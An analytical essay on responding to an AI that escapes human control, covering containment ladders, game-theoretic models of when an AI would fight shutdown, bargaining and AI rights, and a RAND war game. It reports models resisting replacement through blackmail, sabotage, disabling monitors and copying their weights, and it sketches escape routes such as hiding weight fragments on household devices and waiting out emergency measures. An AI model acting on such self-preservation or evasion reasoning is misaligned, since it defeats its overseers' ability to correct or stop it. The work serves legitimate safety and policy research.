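Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of persuading each of ten guards, who decide independently. It would persuade all ten only about once in a thousand attempts. If its chance with each guard were 90%, it would persuade all ten about 35% of the time. An AI with worldwide reach could also try many sites. With a one-in-a-thousand chance at each of 1,000 sites, it would probably succeed at one or more. So extra guards help most if a refusal at one site quickly alerts the others.

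The guards may not decide independently either, because they read the same news and perhaps ask the same AI for advice. The freight-and-power AI could also give all ten the same true reason to cooperate, for example that a hospital will lose power if they refuse.

### Ross Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher has the most complete public plan for what officials should do once an AI is out of control. He first asks whether people could still regain control, even if that took extreme sacrifices. If they couldn't, no response plan will help, and only earlier preparation could have. If they could, he asks whether the loss of control is adversarial or accidental.

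In an adversarial case, an AI intentionally undermines human control. Gruetzemacher sorts these cases by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself:

- A *nuisance rogue* resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access to do much about it.
- An AI in the self-exfiltration window is very capable but still depends on machines that people can identify.
- A swarm of self-copying agents is not especially clever, but its members are so numerous and scattered that people struggle to remove them.
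- A rogue AI, in his narrow sense, is both capable and deeply embedded.

Accidental cases involve no scheming AI. Several AI systems might set off a rapid chain reaction, like a stock market flash crash. In *slow capture*, people hand over more and more work to AI for years until they have forgotten how to do it themselves. The worst cases combine this dependence with the speed of a crash, and can look like deliberate resistance.

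Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, meaning automatic controls that people install in advance and can reset quickly. American stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect equipment when the frequency strays too far, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. A circuit breaker works because an accidental process stops when people separate its parts. It should also *fail safe*, which means that it disconnects the AI if it malfunctions.

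Because an adversary adapts, Gruetzemacher recommends a ladder of increasingly severe measures, an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy. Each step needs approval from a higher level of government than the last and stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. These measures are harder to prepare than circuit breakers because governments have to decide in advance who may order an action that could kill people.

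Both approaches have three classes of severity.

| Class | Limits on critical infrastructure | Steps against an adversarial AI | Circuit breakers for accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or trivial ones; at most, one facility closes | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, specialised AI | Kill switches, sandboxes, compulsory human approval |
| 1 | Significant | Splitting or closing networks, denying computing power, joint action by several countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, controls on computing power |
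| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Closing power and production despite catastrophic harm to people | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links between them |

The classes also determine which of the AI's five kinds of infrastructure people would target. Gruetzemacher lists them roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power. Class 1 measures mainly affect the first three, while Class 2 measures also affect production and power.

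He thinks officials should use a class of measures only when the incident threatens damage on roughly the same scale as the measures. Class 2 requires especially strong evidence, and he would rarely let an automatic breaker trigger it, since a false alarm would be disastrous. A router fault like the one that worried American officials in November 2026 should not be able to switch off a continent. He makes an exception for incidents that leave people unable to organise a response, when a breaker with a very high threshold might be better than nothing.

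The framework has large gaps, most of which Gruetzemacher acknowledges. He doesn't explain how people would detect a loss of control or verify that it was real, though they need to know whether the loss of control is adversarial before they can choose between a ladder and a breaker. The boundaries between classes are vague. He also says little about how countries would work together, although he thinks no single country could manage a widespread incident without help or without violating other countries' sovereignty.

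### Why containment must last until the AI is gone

Gruetzemacher calls the removal of a contained AI *threat neutralization*. If people restore the networks before they have removed every copy, the surviving copies can start work again, and the shutdown will only have delayed them.

The situation after a shutdown may even be worse than before. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights into pieces and hides them on household devices before it is shut down. It leaves behind a small program that monitors the news for reports that governments are lifting the emergency measures, then reassembles the AI and gives it a prompt written in advance. The AI might run very slowly, but it would know how people had responded to its previous attempt.

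An accidental case is usually easier. Engineers might only have to switch off whatever let the AI systems coordinate, then restart them and keep them in a "safe mode" until tests show that the problem has gone. For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher would use Vermeer's hunter AI at this stage rather than for containment, because it works too slowly. He also says that never lifting some of the restrictions is nearly certain to work. People might restore electricity but leave the old networks disconnected, and eventually build new networks and computers. He doubts that anyone would accept this unless the damage was already close to existential.

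Governments would be strongly tempted to end an internet shutdown too early. If engineers needed three months to find every copy of the AI, but cities could manage without the internet for only three weeks, governments would probably reconnect it with copies still hidden. If the AI stayed quiet, this decision would be easier to justify, because ministers could cite two peaceful weeks as evidence that it was gone. Stores of food and fuel would allow the search to continue for longer.

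### Restraining the freight-and-power AI

The freight-and-power AI counts as adversarial on Monday because it reverses its operators' settings, whether or not it means harm. A well-meaning AI that refuses to give up the grid would still adapt to whatever people tried, so a breaker that trips once and resets won't be enough. But the case also has features of slow capture, because companies handed over the work voluntarily and the dispatchers retired. Removing the AI's access therefore won't restore human control unless people can do the work again.

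Class 0 measures are easy to justify. Engineers could watch the AI's data centres more closely and disconnect a few systems that it doesn't need, such as a hospital's own generators. People would learn something about how the AI responds, but they wouldn't regain control of the grid.

Class 1 looks more promising. Its measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach, and the freight-and-power AI runs largely in known data centres. Governments could close some of these sites, ration the AI's computing power and cut the links between regions. The order would matter, because the copies of the AI balance a shared grid and cutting their links without warning could cause a blackout. It would be safer to separate one region at a time, starting where human dispatchers were ready to take over.

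The rule about proportionate damage is hard to apply here because the AI has hurt nobody. If officials count only the harm done so far, they will stop at Class 0 while the AI continues to spread. If they count everything it might do, even a small suspicion could seem to justify Class 2. The wait-or-act model avoids both extremes by weighting harm by its probability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Class 2 shutdown has a 60% chance of beating a hostile AI and leaves a world worth 0.5. The shutdown would then be justified only if the chance that the AI is hostile were at least about 62%. If better food supplies and backup power raised that world's value to 0.7, the required chance would fall to about 42%.

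This supports Gruetzemacher's claim that preparation makes leaders more willing to act, but preparation also makes a drastic mistake more likely. A government that saw a 50% chance of an AI takeover would hold back if it were unprepared and shut off the electricity if it were prepared, and half of those shutdowns would be mistakes.

### Can an AI do good without being able to do harm?

Yudkowsky and Soares object that any channel through which a superintelligence can do good also lets it do harm. For example, the switch that sends electricity to a hospital can also cut it off. If chemists ask a confined superintelligence for a cancer drug, they have to make and test a molecule they may not understand. They could refuse to use anything they don't fully understand, but then they would gain little from the superintelligence.

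The objection is strongest for tasks that people can't check. For many others, people can restrict the AI's influence without cutting it off entirely. A mechanical limiter could let the AI adjust a turbine's speed within a safe range but physically prevent it from spinning the turbine fast enough to break it. The AI could still do some damage by choosing the worst speed in that range, though much less than it could without the limiter. The harm from many small decisions might add up, so limiters only partly resolve the objection.

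*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND paper, makes more practical criticisms. Many of the safeguards RAND recommends have already failed against people. For example, the Stuxnet computer worm crossed an *air gap*, the separation between a protected machine and any outside network. RAND also expects engineers to test and revise their defences repeatedly, which could take years, but a fast takeoff might leave them only weeks.

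Restraint would also take a lot of work, because an AI might not have to defeat everyone. It could kill 1% of the population and frighten the rest into submitting. To prevent that, people would have to protect weapons, water supplies, food, nuclear plants and self-driving cars all over the world, and an AI that invented a new kind of weapon could still get around those protections.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that no defence will be perfect. They want to force an AI to use more time, computing power and energy, and to run a greater risk of getting caught. This is a good reply to the claim that hardening is pointless, because a safeguard that fails one time in five still stops the other four attempts, and each failed attempt may show people what the AI intends. Gruetzemacher adds that the prospect of failure might deter some AIs from trying. But an AI that could make thousands of attempts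 without anyone noticing would eventually get through, so hardening is much less useful when people can't detect failed attempts.

Even the commentary favours trying to restrain such an AI. It recommends giving fewer people access to dangerous weapons and the controls of vital infrastructure, and making an AI persuade a longer chain of people before it could use them. Protecting infrastructure would help against any dangerous AI, including one that a terrorist had stolen or a careless company had released, whereas making one company's AI safe protects only against that AI.

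### Limits built before the AI spreads

Most of the strongest restraints have to be in place before the AI takes power. Gruetzemacher suggests, for example, that autonomous robots could stop working unless they regularly received cryptographic permission from systems that people controlled. The check would be built into the hardware so that software couldn't override it. Similarly, large power plants could have shutdown controls that nobody could disable through a network, and two people would have to be present to restart the plant. He would also monitor equipment for engineering dangerous organisms, since many takeover scenarios depend on it.

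People could try to add such controls after the AI had spread, but they would face new problems. The freight-and-power AI schedules the trains that would deliver the equipment, may have read the designs, and has access to any password that engineers stored on the grid's computers. It would also see every installation as an attempt to restrain it, whereas nobody would have thought the same controls hostile if a new power plant had opened with them.

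Some late restraints don't depend on secrecy or new equipment. Crews can disconnect a cable by hand, and a government can refuse to supply more chips. These work best if people have practised them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that AI developers prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. Gruetzemacher thinks that unless governments regulate developers much more heavily, developers are probably the only people who can stop an adversarial AI while Class 0 measures are still enough.

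Early limits can also weaken over time. A grid operator that has to send two people to restart a plant will notice the cost every year but may never see the benefit. After ten peaceful years, its managers might ask for an exemption, perhaps on the AI's advice. Gruetzemacher also warns that officials may design their protections with only human hackers in mind.

If the robots that repair the freight-and-power AI's data centres had needed a daily permission from the start, people could have withheld it on Monday and stopped the robots by Tuesday. But if the same robots repaired hospitals and water pumps, those repairs would have stopped too, unless the designers had given each group of robots its own permission.

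## Would threats provoke the AI, and could a bargain prevent a fight?

If people stopped the AI's robots, the AI would learn that they were trying to take back control, and it might fight back. The wait-or-act model mostly left this out because it treated the chance of hostility as fixed. But an AI with no wish to harm anyone could decide to fight if it expected people to switch it off.

### An AI that expects to be switched off

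In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) works out when an AI would gain by seizing control. The model divides time into steps, and the AI earns a reward of 1 for each step in which it keeps running. It values later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one step away is worth 99% as much as the same reward now. After each step, people permanently shut the AI down with probability p, and it then earns nothing more.

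The AI can comply for ever or take over at once. If it complies, it can expect a total reward of

1/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)).

If people would never shut the AI down, its total expected reward is 100. A constant 1% risk of shutdown at each step cuts that roughly in half, to about 50.25. If the AI takes over, it gives up the reward for the current step and loses a one-off amount C in the fight, but nobody can switch it off afterwards, so its total is 99 − C. With the 1% risk, the AI is therefore better off taking over if C is less than about 48.75.

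At a risk of 0.1% per step, compliance is worth about 91, and takeover is better for the AI only if its losses from fighting are less than about 8. Below a risk of about 0.01%, the AI wouldn't fight even if fighting itself caused no losses, because the one step's reward it would miss is worth more than the safety it would gain.

Saklakov's algebra is correct, though he calls the AI roughly indifferent in one example where it would lose a quarter of its expected reward by fighting. His results depend heavily on how patient the AI is. At a 1% risk, an AI that could take over for free would do so only if its discount factor was above about 0.91. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 or less would not gain by fighting, whatever the risk. But it would be a poor choice for running a power grid, where repairs have to be planned years ahead. Nobody knows what discount factor a real AI would have, or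 whether one number could describe how it thinks about the future.

Saklakov also claims that almost any AI would try to seize control unless its goals penalised harming people. This is too strong. By his own formula, a completely selfish AI does better to comply if the risk is 1% and it would lose 50 by fighting. Most goals do give an AI some reason to avoid being shut down, but we can't infer how much it would give up to avoid shutdown.

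### When neither side can afford to trust the other

In the second half of Saklakov's paper, people also have a choice. They can trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, people who trust it have to expect an attack, so they would rather shut it down. An AI that expects to be shut down has no reason to cooperate. Saklakov concludes that there is no peaceful equilibrium, meaning no peaceful pair of choices that both sides would stick to. If the AI would lose by fighting, peace becomes possible, but either side might still attack for fear that the other was about to.

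When the AI would neither gain nor lose by fighting, the result depends on whether it chooses to fight or cooperate. It might just as well cooperate, and if people knew it would, they could safely trust it.

A more serious problem is that the risk of shutdown stays the same in Saklakov's model even if people decide to trust the AI. If trusting it meant that they would never shut it down, cooperation would be worth 100 to the AI and takeover at most 99, so even a selfish AI would cooperate. The fight happens because the AI doesn't believe that people will leave it alone, and they may have no way to convince it. They might not want to, either, since they would have to give up the off-switch for an AI that might still be dangerous.

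### What if the AI might lose?

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. Without that assumption, people have much more room to deter the AI. If the AI wins with probability w and gets nothing when it loses, fighting is worth 99w − C to it, so it needs a good chance of winning before it will try.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Value of complying | Highest cost worth paying if victory is certain | Chance of winning needed if fighting is free |
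|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 9% |

A threat to shut the AI down raises the risk in the first column, which makes the AI more willing to gamble. At a 1% risk, it needs a better than 51% chance of winning, but at a 10% risk, a 10% chance is enough. Strong defences make the AI less willing to gamble by reducing its chance of winning or increasing what it would lose by trying.

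Suppose the governments in the Monday case announce that they will replace the freight-and-power AI as soon as they can. This makes compliance less attractive to the AI without making the governments any harder to beat. If they instead train crews to open circuit breakers by hand, they reduce the AI's chance of winning and barely change what it can expect if it complies. Some measures, such as cutting the links between the AI's data centres, would weaken it but also make compliance less attractive, because the AI might take them as the first step towards shutting it down.

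Hidden copies make an AI harder to deter. At a 1% risk, the AI would need a 51% chance of winning to make a takeover worth attempting. If it expected surviving backups to leave it with 20 instead of nothing after a failed takeover, it would need only about 38%. Searching for those backups would therefore help even before a fight began, provided the search didn't alarm the AI too much.

An AI that is growing stronger can also cooperate now and attack later, which is the treacherous turn again. Suppose it has a 40% chance of winning now and will have a 90% chance in ten steps, with a 1% risk of shutdown and no losses from fighting. Attacking now is then worth about 40 to the AI, complying forever about 50, and cooperating for ten steps before attacking about 82.

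If people raise the risk of shutdown to 10%, waiting ten steps is worth only about 34 to the AI, and it does better to attack at once. The threat has then provoked an attack while people still have a 60% chance of winning. Without the threat, they would have faced the same AI later with a 10% chance. So provoking an AI isn't always a mistake, but it is one if the AI would otherwise have stayed peaceful, and people usually won't know whether it would have.

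### Threats with conditions

People can avoid some of this danger by making their threats conditional. Governments could say that they will shut the AI down if it cuts power to a hospital, but will otherwise leave it running. This makes attacking riskier for the AI without making it riskier to behave well.

This works only as well as people can tell whether the AI has kept to the condition. If they would wrongly accuse a well-behaved AI in one step out of a hundred, it faces the same 1% risk as before and may fight for the same reason. False alarms could therefore provoke a peaceful AI even if people never acted on one, as long as the AI expected them to.

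A threat also won't deter an AI with nothing to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that a company can switch off or retrain an AI whenever it likes, because the AI is its property. The company has good reason to do so even if the AI is only partly misaligned, since an AI that shares 80% of its owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40%. An AI that already expects this won't be much deterred by a legal threat to switch it off for bad behaviour.

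Tests of existing models are some evidence that the prospect of shutdown can provoke an AI. Claude's blackmail attempt is one example. Salib and Goldstein cite others, in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models slipped small mistakes into their work, tried to disable the tools that monitored them, or copied what they believed were their own weights to another server. But researchers designed these tests to see whether such behaviour was possible. We can't infer from them how often a threat would provoke an AI that understood its situation well, or whether a stronger defence would have deterred the same AI.

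### Why enemies usually have a deal to make

A fight between people and the freight-and-power AI would wreck power stations, chips and cables that both sides want. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that if both sides know a war will be destructive, they should prefer to agree in advance on roughly what the war would have given them and avoid the losses. He then asks what prevents such agreements.

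Suppose people and the AI are dividing 100 units of electricity and computing power. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would destroy 20 units and leave the rest to the winner. Each side would get an average of 40 units by fighting, so any peaceful split that gives the AI between 40 and 60 is better for both.

More generally, if the AI wins with probability w and war destroys a fraction d of the total, both sides prefer peace as long as the AI's share lies between

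w(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − w)(1 − d).

The gap between these limits is always d, the part that the war would destroy. A deal is therefore possible even if one side is much stronger, but it may be a very bad one for the weaker side. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning, it will accept no less than 72 units, so a deal would leave people with between 8 and 28.

Fearon thinks most of the usual explanations of war don't show why rational leaders fight when they could make a deal that both sides prefer. The lack of a world government means nobody stops states from fighting, but it doesn't by itself explain why they can't find such a deal. A state's fear of a rising rival isn't enough either, because the rival doesn't want to be attacked while it is weak and could offer concessions. He finds two explanations that hold up for rational leaders. Either the sides know different things about their own strength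 and have reasons to lie about it, or they can't trust each other to keep the deal.

He is less convinced by a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, because the two sides can usually take turns or one can compensate the other with something else. The Monday case fits his view quite well, since the AI could keep the freight and return the power stations, or people could run the grid in some regions while the AI ran it in others.

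All this assumes that neither side likes fighting for its own sake. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers AIs that are spiteful, or that would rather punish an opponent forever than accept a settlement they disliked, though he thinks extreme cases are unlikely. Milder spite would still make an AI less averse to fighting and leave fewer deals it would accept. Training could produce such an AI by accident if it rewarded models for beating their opponents, because a model could then raise its score by harming the others, even if it also harmed itself somewhat.

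### Disagreement about strength

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AIs with roughly human levels of power. He thinks humans and AIs could easily lack the things that normally keep enemies at peace, including a shared view of who would win.

In the example of 100 units, suppose that war destroys 20 of them and that people and the AI each think they have a 70% chance of winning. Each side then expects 56 units from a war, which is 70% of the remaining 80. Satisfying both would take 112 units, and only 100 exist. With these losses, no peaceful split can satisfy both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

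Goldstein gives many reasons why people would struggle to estimate an AI's strength. A multiple-choice test score doesn't show how likely an AI is to win a war. AIs often behave unexpectedly in new situations. Biological weapons, which would be terrible for people, might not harm an AI at all. Humans and AIs have also never fought a war that either side could learn from.

Uncertainty alone wouldn't cause a war, because both sides could be unsure who would win and still agree on the odds. But Goldstein expects them to disagree. AIs may analyse evidence very differently from people, and many people may refuse to believe that a machine could fight at all, which amounts to putting humanity's chance of victory at 100%. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff.

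A superintelligence would probably judge the odds better than people could, so most of the error would be human error. The AI might try to correct people's estimate by proving its strength. But if its best protection is a set of hidden backups, it can't prove they exist without helping people find them. If it merely claims to have them, people have good reason to doubt it, since an AI without backups would make the same claim.

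### Shifting power

Two sides that agree on their odds of winning today may still fight if they expect those odds to change. Suppose people and the AI divide 100 units this year and 100 next year. A war this year would settle the division for both years and destroy a fifth of each year's units. People have an 85% chance of winning now, but only a 10% chance next year.

If people fight now, they can expect 136 units over the two years, and the AI can expect 24. Both would do better under a deal that gave people 75 units a year and the AI 25. But next year the AI could expect 72 units from a war, so it would no longer accept 25 and would leave people at most 28. Even if it gave people all 100 units this year, they would get at most 128 over the two years, which is less than the 136 they can expect from attacking now.

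In this example, the AI may sincerely want the deal, but it can't make its promise believable because everyone can see that it will have the power and the motive to break it.

Goldstein expects AIs to gain power in ways that make this problem worse. Companies can make models more capable by using more data and computing power. New abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow, and AIs may increasingly improve themselves. He thinks sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady growth, because two sides can often adjust a deal gradually if the balance of power between them changes slowly. The political scientist Powell (2006) similarly finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem that can lead to war.

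Some deals themselves change the balance of power. Countries find it hard to divide strategic ground such as the Golan Heights, because whoever holds it is better placed to demand more. Goldstein thinks that bargaining over an AI's off-switch or its freedom to improve itself would be hard for the same reason. An AI that let people install an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

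The power stations in the Monday case are strategic ground of this kind. If the AI returns them all, people can switch it off the next day. It might be more willing to return only the stations that supply towns and keep those that supply its data centres. People would then get back much of what they need for daily life but lose one of their best ways to stop the AI later.

### Missing focal points

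Goldstein's third reason is more about how a war would spread than how it would start. Enemies often fight limited wars, in which they avoid certain weapons or leave cities alone. They can do this without a treaty if they both recognise an obvious place to stop, which the strategist Thomas Schelling called a *focal point*. Examples include a coastline and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons.

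Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Both prefer a limited war, but each should limit it only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. A focal point can give them that confidence.

Focal points work best when they protect both sides. Armies spare enemy civilians partly because they want the enemy to spare theirs. An AI may have no civilians, cities or homeland, so people would have little comparable to spare in return. It may also see no special significance in the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, which would make it hard for people to attack the AI without killing civilians.

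This seems the weakest of Goldstein's three reasons in the Monday case. Focal points matter most when enemies can't talk, and the freight-and-power AI has already sent messages to every government. An AI that learned from human writing would also know why people treat hospitals as special. People could offer to leave the cooling systems of certain data centres alone as long as the AI kept the hospitals supplied. These commitments wouldn't be equivalent, but they might be close enough for both sides to follow such a rule.

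### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreements about strength, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, war games that include AIs, and more research into how models make decisions. Developers could also design AIs to weigh evidence as people do, so that the two sides are more likely to agree about who would win. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he would cap the growth of AI capabilities and limit how far AIs can improve other AIs.

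He suggests stranger ways to supply the missing focal points. Developers could keep civilian and military AIs clearly separate, or give AIs physical bodies. Governments could publish a list showing which group of computers they would destroy in return for each human city destroyed, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposals for nuclear war. They could also give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a conflict could stop at the border.

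Goldstein also suggests building AIs with many different designs, so that they would find it harder to unite against people, and including AIs in democratic politics, because democracies rarely fight one another. The evidence for this comes only from human democracies, so it is weak support for predictions about AIs.

Some of these remedies work against each other. If the AIs can't coordinate, no single AI can sign a deal that binds the rest, and Saklakov warns that one AI with a reason to fight could disrupt a peace among many. A territory with its own power stations and factories would give the AI a border to defend, but would also let it become self-sufficient. A cap on capabilities is useful only if it comes early, because by Monday the freight-and-power AI would see a cap as another attempt to weaken it.

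### Legal rights as a route to peace

Goldstein and the law professor Salib propose that governments give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that this would make humans safer, and leave aside whether AIs deserve rights for their own sake. Corporations already have such rights without anyone having to believe that they have feelings.

They start from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. A simple peace treaty wouldn't solve this, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, the victim couldn't go to court.

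They also doubt that giving AIs a right not to be switched off would help much. People couldn't convincingly promise to respect that right as AIs became more powerful. The right would also benefit the AI only at people's expense, so in many cases no version of it would make both sides prefer peace.

Trade can make both sides better off. For example, people might give an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cancer drug. Each contract is small enough for a court to enforce, and millions of contracts over many years could be worth far more than either side would gain by attacking.

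A made-up example shows how trade can change the AI's decision. Suppose a successful attack is worth 60 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 50, so it attacks. Now suppose trade with people brings it another 2 units a year, and it values each year at 90% of the year before. The trade is worth 20 in total, so peace is worth 70, and the AI has a selfish reason to keep the peace.

Rights would also give the AI something to lose. A court can fine an AI that owns property, or cancel its contracts. Salib and Goldstein therefore see private rights as a first step towards laws that AIs would have a reason to obey.

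Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI much better than people at everything could still have reason to trade with them, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour an AI could design 100 machine parts or repair 20 pumps, while a technician could design one part or repair two pumps. The AI gives up five designs for every pump it repairs, while the technician gives up only half a design. The AI therefore gains by designing parts and paying her to repair pumps.

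The reply is sound as long as the AI's time is scarce. If it can easily build another robot, it no longer has to choose between designing parts and repairing pumps. Even with a comparative advantage, the technician might not earn enough to live on, and the AI might prefer taking the land and electricity she uses to buying her work. In the example above, if people's work became worth only half a unit a year, peace would be worth 55 and the AI would attack. Salib and Goldstein claim only that trade could remain worthwhile for much longer than many people expect.

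An AI could also use its property to make itself more powerful. Some argue that this danger is smaller than it looks, since an AI that profits from trade has less reason to attack. But this holds only while trade stays profitable. An AI could trade peacefully for ten years, spend its earnings on robots, and then no longer need its customers.

People might break the bargain too. A parliament that granted AIs property rights could revoke those rights after an election, and an AI would be unwise to ignore that risk. Trade makes this less likely because voters who depended on AI-made medicines would have a reason to object. It is a better safeguard than a promise alone, though governments have seized the property of economically useful minorities before.

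By Monday, offering rights would be riskier. If governments granted them only after the AI had taken the grid, they would reward it for doing so, and other AIs might copy it. Governments would do better to offer the same rights in advance to any AI that stayed within its authority. That would also give the AI more to lose by refusing its first instruction.

### Could an AI make promises that people believe?

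Bargains between humans often fail because neither side can prove that it will keep its word. Clifton suggests that AIs might be better at proving this. An AI could copy itself and let the other side inspect the copy until that side understood what the AI would do. Two AIs could also build a new AI whose goal was to carry out their treaty, and hand control to it.

The same methods might let each side keep its secrets while bargaining. If an AI has a weakness it wants to hide, each side could send a copy to examine the other's copy and report back only what the bargain required. Each side could then show how strong it was without revealing its hidden backups.

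But Clifton mainly discusses deals between AIs, and people would be at a disadvantage in a deal with one. They can't yet read an AI's weights well enough to tell whether it will keep a promise. Even if they could, they would have to check that the copy they inspected matched the thousands that were running. People also have no copies of themselves to offer for inspection in return, so a minister, for example, can't prove to an AI that her successor will honour the deal.

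Clifton doesn't think better commitments would be enough to prevent conflict, even between AIs. Early AIs might become able to start a destructive conflict before they learned how to make themselves transparent. They might also think they had no time to become transparent, if a rival could get ahead of them in the meantime. Some minds may be so complicated that nobody could predict how willing they were to fight without running an enormous simulation.

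Stronger commitments can also make a conflict worse. Suppose governments irrevocably commit to cutting the AI's power on Friday unless it returns every station, and the AI irrevocably commits to keeping at least half. Each side hopes the other will give way, and they fight even though both commitments are completely credible. Clifton suggests that each side could attach a fallback to its commitment, such as a second round of bargaining if the first demands are incompatible. An AI that could make its promises believable could also make its threats believable, and might make threats more often.

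People can make up for some of their disadvantage by relying less on promises. They could exchange one month's supply of spare parts for one power station, then repeat the exchange if both sides kept to it. Neither would lose much if the other cheated. People should be careful about what they give the AI, though, because chips would make it stronger in the next round.

People might give up less by promising to preserve the AI. If they shut it down, they could store its weights and agree to run it again once they knew how to do so safely. If this promise made a shutdown worth 40 to the AI instead of nothing in Saklakov's model, then at a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the value of compliance would rise from about 50 to about 70. The AI would then prefer a free fight only if its chance of winning were above 71%, compared with 51% before.

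The AI would have to believe the promise and care about being restarted. A developer could make such promises to weaker models and keep them, which would give a later AI some evidence that the developer keeps its word. The best time to begin would be while the AI was still confined and people could safely be generous.

### When the AI doesn't need a deal

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs in a wide middle range of power. He thinks bargaining theory doesn't apply to an AI vastly stronger than humanity, just as it doesn't apply to a person who steps on an anthill. The stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting, so it gains almost nothing from peace.

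Fearon's formula shows how little a weak side can bargain for. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of the total, it will accept no less than about 98 of the 100 units, so people could hope for only one or two. Both sides could still do better with a deal than with war, but the AI would lose very little if the deal failed.

Neither threats nor trade would achieve much if such an AI were also self-sufficient. Salib and Goldstein likewise set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, which they consider too strong for law to do much about.

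This limit depends on power rather than intelligence. Salib and Goldstein note that even a superintelligent AI might not reach it if it still needed something from people. The freight-and-power AI still depends on people, so on Monday it is probably within the range where deterrence and bargaining can work. It will leave that range as robots replace the technicians, and both sides can foresee this.

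That brings back the problem of shifting power in a severe form. The AI's willingness to sign a deal is weak evidence that it will keep it, because an AI that planned to take over later would also sign to buy time. People should therefore prefer terms that give them something immediately or slow the change in power, such as a limit on new robots, which inspectors can check by counting the robots. An AI that planned to keep the deal would lose less by accepting such a limit than one that planned to break it.

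After that, people would depend mostly on the AI's preferences. A very powerful AI would lose little by leaving them their one or two units, so even a slight preference for keeping its word or keeping people alive could be enough for it to do so. Without any such preference, it could just as easily take them.

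## Could governments decide and act together?

If people wanted the AI to accept a limit on new robots, somebody would have to negotiate for all of them, and nobody has that authority. The freight-and-power AI sent its message to every government, and the governments may answer differently.

The wait-or-act model treated people as one decision-maker. Real governments could disagree about what to do even if they all put the chance of hostility at 30%. Suppose one country kept its human dispatchers, so successful restraint would leave it with R = 0.9, while its neighbour retired all of its dispatchers and would be left with R = 0.5. If restraint has an 80% chance of beating a hostile AI in both places, the first country should act once the chance of hostility passes 12%, but the second only once it passes 56%. At 30%, the first would therefore be right to act and the second would be right to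 wait.

Governments could start a fight with the AI much more easily than they could organise a winning one, because winning may need many of them to act together. Any one government can bomb a data centre, so the most frightened may decide for the rest. If 20 governments are able to attack, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmless AI for a hostile one, there is about a 64% chance that at least one attacks it. A worldwide shutdown, however, can fail if a few countries keep their data centres running. If each of 20 governments has an independent 90% chance of joining, there is only about a 12% chance that all of them join.

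### Why some people would side with the AI

Many people would protect the AI because they need it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this dependence could develop without any plot. Companies that refuse to let AI make decisions lose business to those that allow it, and an army that gives up AI becomes weaker than its rivals. AI-run operations then move too fast for people to follow, so managers buy more AI to keep up. By Monday, a hospital director might oppose, perhaps rightly, any interference with the freight-and-power AI because it delivers her patients' medicine.

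Some governments would profit from the AI. A country that hosts the AI's data centres might get cheap electricity in return. If other countries closed their data centres, the AI would need the remaining ones more and could offer more to keep them open. Each government that joined a shutdown would therefore give the others more reason to stay out. The AI could also offer a weak state protection from a stronger neighbour. The state could accept without trusting the AI, as long as it feared the neighbour more.

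The AI could also pay or threaten people. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an escaped AI might get money by hacking and stealing cryptocurrency, as North Korea has done to take billions, and might blackmail opponents with their private messages. Other people might sincerely think that the AI governs better than their politicians do, and they would have some evidence if ten years had passed without a blackout.

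A million admirers of the AI could make a shutdown unpopular, but a few hundred grid engineers could prevent one by refusing to open the breakers. Governments would be foolish to treat all of these people as traitors. A hospital director, for example, would probably cooperate if she were given a generator and a month of supplies. Counter-intelligence officers could then concentrate on people who helped the AI for money, from fear or out of conviction.

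### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has simulated a crisis of this kind with people who might have to manage a real one. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the senior US National Security Council officials who advise the president.

In the first turn, somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have found that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

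In the first turn, the participants' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
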